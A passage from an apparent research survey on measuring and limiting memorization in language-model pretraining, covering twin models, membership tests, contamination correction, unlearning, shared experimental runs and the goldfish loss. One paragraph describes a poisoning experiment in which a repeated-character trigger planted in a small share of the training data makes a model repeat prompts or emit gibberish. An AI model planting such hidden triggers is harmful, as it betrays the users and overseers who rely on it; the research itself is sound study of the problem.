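At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter models on every task, and their memorization became measurable with fewer copies. For example, on biographies with 16 copies, Min-K%++ (one of the membership scores described earlier) had an AUC of 0.715 for the smaller model and 0.892 for the larger one, both trained on 500 billion tokens.

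These models allow a better test of size than the Pythia family, where larger models had lower learning rates. Hubble's two sizes have the same learning rates, batch size and data. The shared rate may still suit one size better than the other, and the fine-tuning experiments of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed that the choice of rate can reverse the result of such a comparison. The Hubble results therefore show only that size increases memorization under one training recipe.

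The arrangement of the parameters had a smaller effect. Wei and colleagues trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter model with 8 and 32 layers instead of 16, and adjusted the width to keep the parameter count about constant. The deeper model memorized slightly more and the shallower one slightly less.

### Different measures give different answers

The number of copies needed to detect memorization depends on the test. For the Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had detectably lower loss at 4 copies. When the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens and asked for an exact continuation, a difference appeared only at 16 copies, so a study that measured only exact reproduction would have missed the effect at 4.

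The paired sentences are another sensitive test of memorization. The researchers inserted one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a model that had memorized neither should assign the inserted sentence the higher probability half the time. The models began to favour the inserted sentence when the training data contained 4 copies of it. Because the two sentences mean the same thing, this result reflects memorization of the wording, not just the facts.

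A book's popularity had little effect on memorization. The researchers expected passages from well-known Gutenberg books to be easier to memorize because the web pages would contain more discussion of them. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference between books with more than 5,000 downloads and those with fewer than 100, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight one. Despite the earlier worry about reviews and summaries of famous books, such discussion added little in Hubble once the researchers had removed matching text. However, they could not assign popularity at random, and popular books may also differ in style.

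How well the models recalled details from the biographies depended on the prompt. Each biography lists a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. When the prompt contained most of a biography that appeared 16 times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing detail almost every time. When the prompt contained only the person's name, accuracy was much lower. The gap was clearest for the identifier, which the perturbed models could generate after the full preceding text but not after the name alone. A test that used only names would have missed that the identifier was stored in the parameters.

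Wei and colleagues also trained two models on reworded versions of each biography instead of identical copies. With the most helpful prompts, accuracy at 8 billion parameters fell from 100% to 89%. But at high copy counts, the model trained on rewordings did better than the original when prompted with only the name, so exact repetition is not always the best way to teach a fact. A search for exact copies in the training data would have missed these rewordings.

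### What inserted test questions do to a benchmark score

After a single copy, the models trained on 100 billion tokens were more accurate on PopQA (questions about facts), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). In the conference version of their paper, Wei and colleagues claim this effect only for "some test sets".

Accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmarks mostly did not improve. It rose slightly on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, and fell on WinoGrande and a few other versions of HellaSwag. The researchers suggest that a model can memorize a small number of test questions but can't learn the task from so few.

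WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two names belongs in a blank. Its items come in pairs with opposite answers. A made-up example is "Maria lent Joan an umbrella because ___ had two" and the same sentence ending in "had none". Wei and colleagues inserted only one item from each pair, some as complete sentences with the right name filled in and others as multiple-choice questions followed by the answer.

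The perturbed models did worse on the partners of inserted items than on items unrelated to anything inserted, because a stored answer such as "Maria" is wrong for the partner. If training had taught the models to use the end of the sentence to pick the name, they should have done better on the partners.

Accuracy also fell as the number of copies increased when items inserted as multiple-choice questions were tested as complete sentences. Rewriting a leaked benchmark to get a clean score may therefore underestimate the model's ability if the new version is close enough to trigger the memory but different enough that the memory doesn't help.

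Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions did no better than guessing on the originals. But the model without contamination scored only 28% after the same amount of training, which is barely better than guessing. A stronger model might have used what it learned from the paraphrases to answer the originals.

### Grading membership tests

Because Wei and colleagues chose the held-out texts at random, Hubble avoids the distribution shift that made datasets like WikiMIA unreliable. Each score also corresponds to a known number of inserted copies. The table shows AUCs for passages from unpopular Gutenberg books, with the held-out passages as non-members. All the models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

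| Copies | Loss, 8B perturbed | Min-K%++, 8B perturbed | Min-K%++, 1B perturbed | Min-K%++, 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.513 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.530 | 0.493 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.605 | 0.499 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.825 | 0.484 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.543 |

The tests barely beat guessing on passages inserted once, but they are almost perfect on the larger model when passages are inserted 64 times. A single AUC for a corpus with unknown copy counts could therefore fall almost anywhere in this range. For all inserted passages together, Min-K%++ scored 0.666 on the larger model, but that score depends on the mix of copy counts the researchers chose.

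The last column is a check on the others. The standard model trained on none of these passages, so its AUC should be 0.5 apart from chance differences between the groups. Probably only a hundred or so passages have 256 copies, so chance could move the AUC by about 0.03, and a value of 0.543 is unremarkable. At one copy, the standard model's 0.517 suggests that part of the perturbed model's 0.545 also comes from slightly easier passages, which would make the trace of a single copy even weaker than it appears.

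No score was best in every setting. Min-K%++ beat plain loss at 4 and 16 copies but fell behind it at 64 and 256 on the larger model, a drop Wei and colleagues call surprising. An evaluation using only heavily repeated text would have wrongly ranked plain loss above Min-K%++ for ordinary text.

A later study of the same pair suggests that poor scores are not the only reason for weak detection at one copy. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a score that subtracts the standard twin's log-probability for the same question, which removes most of the effect of the question's difficulty. They intended it as an upper limit on what the other scores could achieve. At one copy, its AUC was only 0.529 on MMLU and 0.560 on PopQA. At 16 copies on MMLU, it reached 0.741, below the 0.789 of Min-K%++, which needs no twin. One twin is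 evidently not a perfect reference, probably because two training runs differ in many small ways unrelated to the question. LiRA averages over many reference models for this reason.

### Correcting a contaminated score

Wei and colleagues (2026) mainly use the twins to test whether a developer can recover the score a model would have had without contamination. They propose "spiking", or deliberately putting a few test questions into the training data at known rates. Because the developer knows which questions went in, they can use them to learn how a membership score relates to the chance that a question was in the training data.

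The best of their methods generally combines two estimates for each question. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answered question *i* correctly and 0 if not. Let $m_i$ be the estimated probability that the question was in the training data, and $c_i$ the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without that exposure. The corrected score over *n* questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i c_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\right]$$

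A correct answer with $m_i$ = 0.9 and $c_i$ = 0.4 counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a point instead of a full point. The researchers obtained $m_i$ from Min-K%++ and $c_i$ from the confidence in the right answer of Qwen3 8B, another company's model. A simpler method uses only $m_i$ and gives less weight to questions that were probably in training.

To test the methods, they repeatedly drew 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated, and compared each corrected score with the standard twin's actual score. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

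| Contaminated questions | No correction | Less weight on likely members | Both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 64 or 256 copies, easy questions only | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| 64 or 256 copies, hard questions only | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The uncorrected errors also show how much the copies helped. Since 30% of the questions were contaminated, an inflation of 13.1 points over the whole test means about 44 points on the contaminated questions. For hard questions, the same calculation gives about 97 points, which means the perturbed model correctly answered nearly all of the contaminated hard questions, while the standard model got nearly all of them wrong.

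Correction works well when contamination is heavy and unrelated to difficulty. When each leaked question appears only once in the training data, correction barely helps, but there is also little to correct. When only easy questions leaked, correction made the score much less accurate, because the model would have answered those questions correctly anyway. A developer who doesn't know which kind of question leaked can't tell which row of the table applies.

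The simpler method needed only about 10 spiked examples, whereas estimating what the model would have answered took several hundred to match it. The spiked examples could also come from a different source. When calibrated on Wikipedia passages, with Min-K% as the score, the simpler method had an error of 5.5 points on heavily contaminated MMLU, compared with 4.7 when calibrated on MMLU itself.

The twins sometimes gave different answers even to clean questions, so the simulation used the standard model's answers for those and the perturbed model's answers only for contaminated ones. This removes noise that a developer with a single model would not have to correct, but it also removes any effect that leaked questions have on the others. The researchers count this spillover as ordinary generalization, but on WinoGrande it lowered accuracy on held-out items, so a "corrected" score for a real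 model could still include some damage from contamination. The simulation also includes only exact copies of test questions, whereas leaked questions are often reworded.

### Removing memorized text afterwards

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove certain information without retraining it from scratch. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on the 8-billion-parameter perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens. Two, RMU and Representation Rerouting, alter the model's internal activations on the target text. The third, SatImp, changes how much weight each token has in the unlearning loss.

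The researchers divided the biographies with 256 copies in half, and did the same with the unpopular-book passages with 256 copies. The methods were supposed to remove one half and leave the other alone. Both halves contain the same kind of text with the same number of copies, so a method that damages the second half is removing too much. The held-out texts served as a further check. The goal was to match the standard twin, which had never trained on the inserted text, on the half to be removed, and to match the original perturbed model on the other half and the held-out texts.

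No method reached this goal at any of the settings tried, though SatImp came closest. All three made the model behave more like the standard twin on the target texts, but they did the same on the texts they should have kept, and they made the held-out texts less likely. The methods therefore seem to remove what the model learned about such texts in general, not only about the chosen ones. The results were similar when the researchers gave the methods the other half of the texts as examples of what to preserve.

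The standard twin is a slightly idealized target because it lacks all the inserted texts, not just the half to be removed. A model retrained without only that half would still have learned the template from the other biographies, so it may predict the removed biographies better than the standard twin does. Matching the twin exactly on these biographies could therefore mean forgetting too much. The methods' damage to the other half is still a fault, since a properly retrained model would have memorized those texts.

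### Scale, realism and cost

Hubble's largest training corpus has 500 billion tokens, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, 30 times as many. If dilution continues at that scale, a commercial model of the same size would memorize a text repeated 16 times much more weakly. But commercial models can also have far more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more. The copy counts at which Hubble's models begin to memorize are therefore a poor guide to the counts for a commercial model, even if larger corpora still weaken memorization and larger models still strengthen it.

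The insertions are also tidier than real data. Every inserted text is a complete document with a marker on each side, and no copy runs past the end of a training sequence. In real training data, a phone number is more likely to appear in the middle of a long page, and a book is far longer than one sequence. The inserted copies are identical except for the rewordings in two of the models, whereas copies on the web often differ slightly.

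Wei and colleagues trained one model for each core condition. Randomly assigning hundreds or thousands of texts makes comparisons between copy counts within that model reliable, but adding more texts can't show how much a second training run would have differed. A difference of a point or two between paired models on a whole benchmark could therefore be due to chance in training, though a large jump between 1 and 64 copies inside one model could not. Three smaller models, each with only one of the three groups of texts, behaved like the combined model on their own group, which gives some reassurance that the results would repeat.

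More runs would take a lot of compute. The project used about 200,000 GPU hours on Nvidia A100s. Training on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 GPU hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 7,620 for an 8-billion-parameter model. At the same speed, each of the two largest models would take about 38,000, so repeating that pair five times would take nearly twice as many GPU hours as the whole project.

Other researchers can avoid some of this computation by starting from the existing models. Wei and colleagues saved 243 checkpoints for each model trained on 500 billion tokens and 52 for each core model trained on 100 billion. They also released the optimizer states, the running averages that the training program needs to resume where it stopped. To test a new factor, a researcher can therefore continue training two copies of one checkpoint with a single difference between them, as Huang and colleagues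 did with Pythia.

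## Running many insertion experiments in one training run

A separate training run for each factor gives the cleanest comparison, but every new question adds another run. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) used 32 runs of nearly ten hours each to compare models with twins that differed by one inserted row of training data. Hubble reduced the number of runs by putting 16 datasets into the same run. *Train Once, Answer All*, by Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk, combined ten experiments on largely unrelated questions in one run. Training their main model took 15 days on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Ten separate runs would have taken 150 days, and training a model for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of the experiments would have taken about 42 years.

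### Ten experiments in 210 billion tokens

The main model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk built its twin from OLMo-2-1B, which the Allen Institute for AI had already released with its checkpoints and data order, so they did not need to train one from scratch. They started their own model from the same initial parameters and used the same batches in the same order, except where they swapped in experimental texts. The institute's run was much longer, so its learning rate was still high after 210 billion tokens. To make the two models comparable, they continued training from the institute's checkpoint at step 90,000 and lowered the learning rate to zero over the next 10,000 steps, as they did with their own model. They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the altered data, but these have no twins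 because the OLMo 2 suite has no models of those sizes.

Together the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data. Five repeated earlier studies and three were new. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted the texts for the other two but reported no results from them.

To study benchmark contamination, they inserted the correct answers to 17,000 questions from seven benchmarks, with 4, 12, 36 or 144 copies of each, and held out another 10,000 questions. Contamination inflated accuracy by about 1 percentage point at 4 copies and 19 points at 144. An earlier study led by Bordt also found that the effect grows with the number of copies, though the effects it found were larger.

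One of the two memorization experiments repeated Liu and colleagues' deletion test. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose 1,000 sequences that the OLMo checkpoint could complete exactly, and replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of one. The new model still completed 74.4% of the 1,000, compared with up to 40% in the original study. Near-duplicates of licences and other boilerplate may explain the higher figure.

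The other memorization experiment added canaries to the ends of made-up conversations. Panda and colleagues had found that in fine-tuning, a rare token makes a text easier to detect than a random token or one to which the model assigns low probability. The same was true in pretraining. With a rare token, increasing the number of copies from 1 to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk.

To test poisoning, Bordt and Pawelczyk followed a study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues and trained the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger, here an unusual character repeated ten times. One trigger made the model repeat the user's prompt, and another made it produce gibberish. Poisoned texts made up 0.1% of the training data for the first trigger and 0.01% for the second. Both attacks worked, and without a trigger the model behaved much like its twin.

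Bordt and Pawelczyk aimed to reproduce only the patterns of the earlier results, and the replications do so without matching the numbers. This is weak evidence that the experiments did not affect each other, because an interaction that shifted results by a few points would not have changed any of the patterns. The smaller contamination effect could come from OLMo's newer training recipe or from the other nine experiments. Separating these two explanations would require a run with the contamination experiment alone.

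### The no-interference assumption

A shared run gives the right answer for each experiment only if the other experiments don't change its outcome. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the outcome of experiment *i* when the training run includes the set of experiments *S*. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if, for every experiment *i* and every set *T* of the others,

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

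The *d* means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though they need not match exactly in every run. Statisticians call this equality the no-interference assumption. A vaccine trial violates it when vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours.

Wei and colleagues give the example of a heavily repeated test question affecting how well a model memorizes a paraphrase. Suppose one experiment inserts a question about the Treaty of Tordesillas 256 times, and another inserts, just once, an encyclopedia passage containing nearly the same sentence. The model may then give the passage a high probability because of the question, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had memorized the passage from one copy.

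Some conflicts between experiments are easy to foresee. Bordt and Pawelczyk searched the texts of all the other experiments for the 1,000 deleted sequences, to make sure that no experiment put one back. They also gave the two poisoning attacks different triggers, because the model would otherwise have had to learn two incompatible responses to the same trigger. Zhang and colleagues had used one trigger for every attack.

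Other effects spread through a whole kind of text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured one by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training with added documents. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair at random. On arXiv papers that the new model had never seen in training, its log-probability per token was 0.0421 higher than the official model's. Inserting a paper raised its log-probability by a further 0.0232 per token. Comparing the two models on the inserted papers alone would therefore have made the effect of insertion look nearly three times as large as it was. Difference-in-differences removes this shared improvement, but not an effect that reaches only one document of a pair.

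Insertions can also interfere with each other through competition. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues described a "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most memorized examples causes a model to memorize others that had seemed safe. Heavily repeated insertions could in principle have the opposite effect and crowd out weaker memories.

### Testing for dependence before the full run

Bordt and Pawelczyk's test replaces full training runs with many short ones, which they can do before committing to the expensive run:

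1. Choose one number to measure for each experiment, such as accuracy on simple maths problems or the average loss on the inserted texts.
2. Take an existing checkpoint, here OLMo-2-1B after 210 billion tokens, and measure all these outcomes.
3. Train a copy of the checkpoint for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by one experiment's texts, then measure every outcome again.
4. Return to the original checkpoint and repeat this for each of the other experiments.
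5. Train one more copy with the texts of all the experiments together, about 10% of the data.

The changes from the starting checkpoint form a table. With invented figures, in percentage points, three experiments might give:

| Texts inserted | Maths accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Prompts leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | +45 | 0 | 0 |
| Test questions | +1 | +12 | 0 |
| Poisoned chats | 0 | −1 | +60 |
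| All three | +44 | +12 | +59 |

The diagonal entries, from +45 to +60, show each experiment's effect on its own outcome. The other entries in the first three rows show effects on the other experiments' outcomes and should be close to zero. The last row should match the diagonal. If the maths problems had raised benchmark accuracy by 8 points, those two experiments would not belong in the same run.

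Scores also drift during ordinary training, so Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without insertions and measured the outcomes every 100 steps. They treat a change as real if it exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest of these 20 measurements.

They checked that the test could detect dependence by applying it to ten standard benchmarks, some of which have similar questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of one of their own experiments on another. This result was the same with a much later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

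The test is better at finding large interactions than small ones. It covered nine experiments, giving 72 off-diagonal entries. A threshold with a 5% error rate would flag three or four of these by chance. The test flagged none, so its threshold is probably stricter and could miss modest effects. On the maths problems, the larger models' scores fluctuated by about a point anyway, which would hide any interaction of that size.

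The test does not suit the tenth experiment, the deletion of memorized sequences. That experiment keeps certain texts out of training from the start, but the checkpoint had already trained on them, so leaving them out for another 100 steps would change almost nothing. The experiment accounts for 1.1 billion of the 3.7 billion changed tokens and is one of the two that deal most directly with memorization.

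A hundred steps with a high dose may also be a poor substitute for 100,000 steps with a low one. The short run would miss interactions that build up slowly, and some that it does show might fade in a full run. Fading may explain why the full model, which trained on answers to 17,000 benchmark questions, scored 55.15% on the 10,000 held-out questions, slightly below its twin's 55.51%.

### Hubble's single-domain models

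Wei and colleagues used full training runs to test whether the inserted texts interfered with each other. They trained three models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the privacy texts and one with only the test questions. They compared each with the perturbed model of the same size, which had all three. On passages and paraphrases, the perturbed model matched the copyright model at each number of copies. It also matched the other two models on their own texts.

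This check avoids the main weakness of the short test, because the texts appear at their real frequency throughout training. It took about 3,400 GPU hours, and would have taken nearly 23,000 at 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues did not run it at that size, although larger models memorize more and might therefore show more interference.

The comparison can detect an average effect of one domain on another. If the test questions had generally made book passages harder to memorize, the copyright model would have memorized them better than the perturbed one. The comparison can't detect interference within a domain, because both models were trained on all of that domain's texts. The ELLie items that shared a first sentence would have contaminated each other just as much in the model with only test questions. An average over hundreds of passages also wouldn't reveal that one question had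 affected one paraphrase. Wei and colleagues say that checking all such interactions would be impractical, and they claim minimal interference only for results averaged over a domain.

Random assignment keeps the remaining interactions from systematically favouring the inserted texts, as it does with leftover near-duplicates. The difference between inserted and held-out texts estimates the effect of adding a text to a corpus that already contains the other insertions. This may differ from the effect of adding it to a corpus without them.

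### Effects that cancel on average

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the resulting model. Privacy auditors traditionally test whether a training method respects this limit by running it hundreds or thousands of times on two datasets that differ in one example. A one-run audit instead randomly includes or leaves out each of many examples, trains once, and guesses from the model which ones were included. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) proves that interference between the examples fundamentally limits such audits.

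Their simplest case is a program that reads a list of zeros and ones and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd. Changing any entry flips the output. But if the other entries are random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that entry is, so the entry's average effect is zero and the output of a single run gives no information about it.

This program shows that strong interactions can occur even when the average effect is near zero. A language model is very different, and its inserted texts have average effects that researchers can easily measure. Keinan and colleagues also found that interference remains a serious obstacle when auditing DP-SGD, the standard training method with a differential privacy guarantee. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) improved one-run audits by selecting canaries that interfere less with each other, but audits with many runs still performed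 better.

### One seed and one recipe

Even without interference between experiments, all the results of a shared run depend on the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the run forgot unusually fast, the results for all 17,000 contaminated questions would reflect that, and, as with Hubble, randomly assigning more questions would not show how much a second run would differ. A single run also cannot show whether the experiments are independent, because the definition of independence compares distributions over possible runs and each full run supplies only one outcome per experiment.

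The ten experiments also share a corpus, a batch size and a learning-rate schedule. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained models of four sizes and found that many of the effects grow with size, but they trained each size only once, with the same data changes. Banaei and colleagues likewise limit their findings to one model with 1 billion parameters at one stage of its training.

Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend shared runs for experiments that need only small changes to the data, because a large change could alter the model's general behaviour and so affect the results of the other experiments. A different loss function or architecture affects how the model learns every text, so testing one requires a separate run.

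## Changing the training objective or the network while the corpus stays the same

The models in each matched family described so far differ in their training texts. An experimenter can also train models on the same texts and change the training objective or the network. Comparing inserted with held-out texts inside one model can't measure the effect of such a change, so the experimenter has to compare whole models. Memory Dial compares models that differ in a single number in the loss function. Other researchers have made larger changes by rearranging the text, leaving some tokens out of the loss, or reserving part of the network for individual texts.

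### Filling in the middle

In ordinary left-to-right training, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. But when a programmer wants a model to fill a gap in existing code, the code after the gap is also available. Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to use that later text by cutting a document at two random points and moving the middle piece to the end, with markers to identify the pieces. If the cuts fall after "old" and "harbour", "The old ferry left the harbour at dawn" becomes "The old", then "at dawn", then "ferry left the harbour". The model still predicts one token at a time, but it predicts the middle piece with the text on both sides as context. DeepSeek-V3 and Code Llama are among the models trained this way.

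*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares memorization in two models with the 3-billion-parameter architecture of Llama 3.2, one trained left to right and the other with fill-in-the-middle. About 95% of the training text was web pages. The rest was 33,720 excerpts of 4,096 tokens, each from a different Project Gutenberg book. The researchers divided the excerpts into 12 groups of equal average difficulty and gave each group a set number of copies, from 1 to 128. The fill-in-the-middle model received all the book excerpts and half the web pages in rearranged form. It trained on 102.81 billion tokens and the left-to-right model on 102.58 billion, a difference partly due to the markers added to the rearranged text.

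The researchers then gave each model 100 tokens from a book in normal order and computed the probability that it would generate the book's next 32 tokens under top-40 sampling. They tested ten windows per excerpt and counted a window as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%. The left-to-right model had 3,279 extractable windows (about 1.0% of the total), and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230 (about 0.7%).

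The fill-in-the-middle model scored slightly higher on looser measures. One of these, ROUGE-L, is the length of the longest series of tokens that the output and the true text share in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the true text. The fill-in-the-middle model averaged 0.198 and the other model 0.190. The true token was among the 40 most probable 87.09% of the time for the fill-in-the-middle model and 86.18% for the other.

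### Why the ranking depends on length and repetition

The two results are compatible because exact extraction multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. To reach the 0.1% threshold, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be at least 0.71 for a 20-token target, 0.81 for a 32-token target, and 0.87 for a 50-token target. At 128 copies, the fill-in-the-middle model gave more windows a moderate probability, while the left-to-right model gave more windows a very high one.

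Suppose the fill-in-the-middle model gives every token in ten windows a probability of 0.8, while the left-to-right model gives every token 0.95 in four of those windows and 0.6 in the other six. With 20-token targets, the fill-in-the-middle model has ten extractable windows and the left-to-right model has four. With 50-token targets, the counts are zero and four.

As the number of copies increased, extraction from the left-to-right model rose early and then began to level off. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model started lower but rose roughly in a straight line up to 128 copies, so it could overtake the left-to-right model. It needed more copies to do so when the target was longer. (For 32-token targets at 128 copies, the paper is inconsistent about which model was ahead.) The totals of 3,279 and 2,230 therefore depend on the chosen copy counts and target length, and a study with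 shorter targets or more repetition could have reversed their order.

### Copies that differ from one another

In left-to-right training, all 128 copies of an excerpt are identical, whereas fill-in-the-middle training cuts each copy at new points. If the cuts are equally likely to fall anywhere in the excerpt, about 94% of copies keep a given 132-token test window intact. But the window's position and the text before it change from copy to copy.

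In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found that putting other text before a passage in training can greatly reduce how much of it a model reproduces, under ordinary left-to-right training. When their 8-billion-parameter model had seen 128 copies of a book passage, its 500-token continuations had an average ROUGE-L of 0.965. In another run, with 4,000 tokens of varying book text in front of each copy, ROUGE-L fell to 0.181, about the score for two unrelated texts. Yet the model in that run had stored a good deal about the repeated passages that it did not reproduce, since the perplexity of the true continuation was only 3.6 for passages with 128 copies, compared with 82 for those with one.

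Variation in the text surrounding each copy may therefore explain why extraction under fill-in-the-middle starts so slowly. Von Arx and Dieudonné's comparison can't confirm this, because their two models also differ in text order and markers. Training a third model with the same cut points for every copy of an excerpt would isolate the effect of the variation. The researchers also note that they can't trace a tested passage to the particular middle pieces the model saw in training.

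The prompt is another possible explanation, since the fill-in-the-middle model never saw the books in plain order. But von Arx and Dieudonné also tested it in the fill-in-the-middle format, with markers. With all 100 tokens of context before the gap, the true token was among the model's top 40 predictions 85.52% of the time. This is slightly less than with the plain prompt, so on this measure the plain prompt does not seem to have hidden any memorization. With all the context after the gap, the figure was 77.60%. Replacing the text before the gap with an unrelated passage also hurt the model's predictions more than replacing the text after it.

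Von Arx and Dieudonné conclude that differences in ability do not explain their results, because the models scored within one percentage point of each other on seven benchmarks. But on four of the seven, including MMLU, both models did about as well as guessing, so those tests could not have revealed a difference. On Wikipedia text, the fill-in-the-middle model had a perplexity per word of 26.98, compared with 25.25 for the other model. Over 24 words, roughly the length of a 32-token target, this gap makes a passage about five times less probable under the fill-in-the-middle model. The gap may be smaller on memorized text, but worse general prediction could account for some of the missing extractions. A smaller pair of 1-billion-parameter models had almost equal perplexities and showed the same pattern on ROUGE-L, though exact extraction from them was too rare to compare.

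### The goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, kept the text in order but left some of its tokens out of the loss. The model still reads every token as context for later ones. It just gets no training in predicting the dropped ones. For a text of *L* tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

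where $G_i$ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens kept. On average the method drops one token in *k*. To reproduce the text later, the model has to guess at every gap, and a wrong guess usually takes it off the original.

The program needs to drop the same tokens from the loss in every copy of a passage. If it dropped tokens at random, a token missing from one copy would usually be present in the next, and the model would eventually learn the whole passage. Dropping every fourth token fails in a similar way when the passage starts at a different position in another document. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash, a function that turns the preceding *h* tokens into a fixed but random-looking number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 1/*k*, the program drops the next token. The example below treats words as tokens, with *h* = 3, *k* = 4 and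 invented hash values.

| Preceding three words | Hash | Next word | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old ferry | 0.61 | left | Yes |
| old ferry left | 0.83 | the | Yes |
| ferry left the | 0.12 | harbour | No |
| left the harbour | 0.47 | at | Yes |
| the harbour at | 0.70 | dawn | Yes |

Every exact copy of this sentence leaves out "harbour". But if another website writes "boat" instead of "ferry", the hash before "harbour" changes, perhaps to 0.58, and the model learns "harbour" from that version. The changed word affects only the next three hashes, and after that both versions leave out the same words again.

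Dropping tokens from the loss protects long passages much better than short ones. Hans and colleagues consider a hypothetical model that gives a probability of 0.999 to each token in the loss and 0.95 to each dropped token, which it predicts from general knowledge alone. With one token in three dropped, the model has about a 1% chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly, compared with 77% if no tokens are dropped. For 16 tokens, the chances are 75% and 98%.

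The most extreme test in "Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" (2024) trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at *k* = 4. Another test trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia texts repeated 50 times each. With the goldfish loss at *k* = 3 and *k* = 4, the models' ROUGE-L scores on these texts mostly overlapped with those of a model that had never seen them. At *k* = 4, 81.4% of the outputs first diverged from the original at a token dropped from the loss, which is strong evidence that dropping tokens is what kept the model from reproducing the texts.

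The goldfish models still stored information about the texts. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a membership test based on the zlib score identified 88.5% of the repeated texts in the model with *k* = 4, compared with 99.75% in the ordinary model. The same test did no better than guessing on the model that had never seen the texts, so the repeated texts were not simply easier. A test based on plain loss identified 8.45% of the repeated texts in the goldfish model, compared with 97.6% in the ordinary model. The goldfish loss prevents long exact copies far more effectively than it prevents memorization.

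### Tokens read and tokens learned from

With *k* = 4, a goldfish model that reads 20 billion tokens computes its loss on only 15 billion of them. Hans and colleagues found that the goldfish model's validation loss (its loss on held-out text) was higher than the ordinary model's when the two were matched on tokens read. When they were matched on tokens in the loss instead, with the goldfish model reading 26.7 billion tokens so that both had 20 billion in the loss, the final validation losses were nearly identical.

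Matching by tokens read keeps the corpus and most of the computation equal, so it measures how much a developer with a fixed supply of text would lose. Matching by tokens in the loss tests whether the model learns as much as usual from the remaining tokens, but it requires the model to read a third more text, which complicates a study of memorization. Adding new text makes the repeated passages a smaller share of the corpus, which alone weakened memorization in the Hubble experiments, while a second pass over old text changes the exposure counts.

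Hans and colleagues also matched the number of tokens in the loss by using larger batches. But Xu and colleagues found that batch size affects memorization too. With the total number of tokens fixed, ROUGE-L on heavily repeated text was up to 0.15 higher with their largest batches than with their smallest, probably because larger batches mean fewer updates. Matching by tokens read is therefore the cleaner comparison for memorization, though it leaves the goldfish model with fewer tokens in the loss.

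The changed objective did not systematically lower the benchmark scores of Hans and colleagues' models, even when the number of input tokens was held equal. Validation loss had shown a difference that did not appear in the benchmarks, so equal benchmark scores do not establish that two objectives produce equally good models.

### Larger comparisons

Xu and colleagues mostly avoided the matching problem by dropping only 2% of tokens (*k* = 50, with *h* also 50). They trained ordinary and goldfish models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 83 billion tokens, 2% of which came from Gutenberg books. They inserted 500 book sequences of 8,192 tokens for each of several exposure counts, from 1 to 128.

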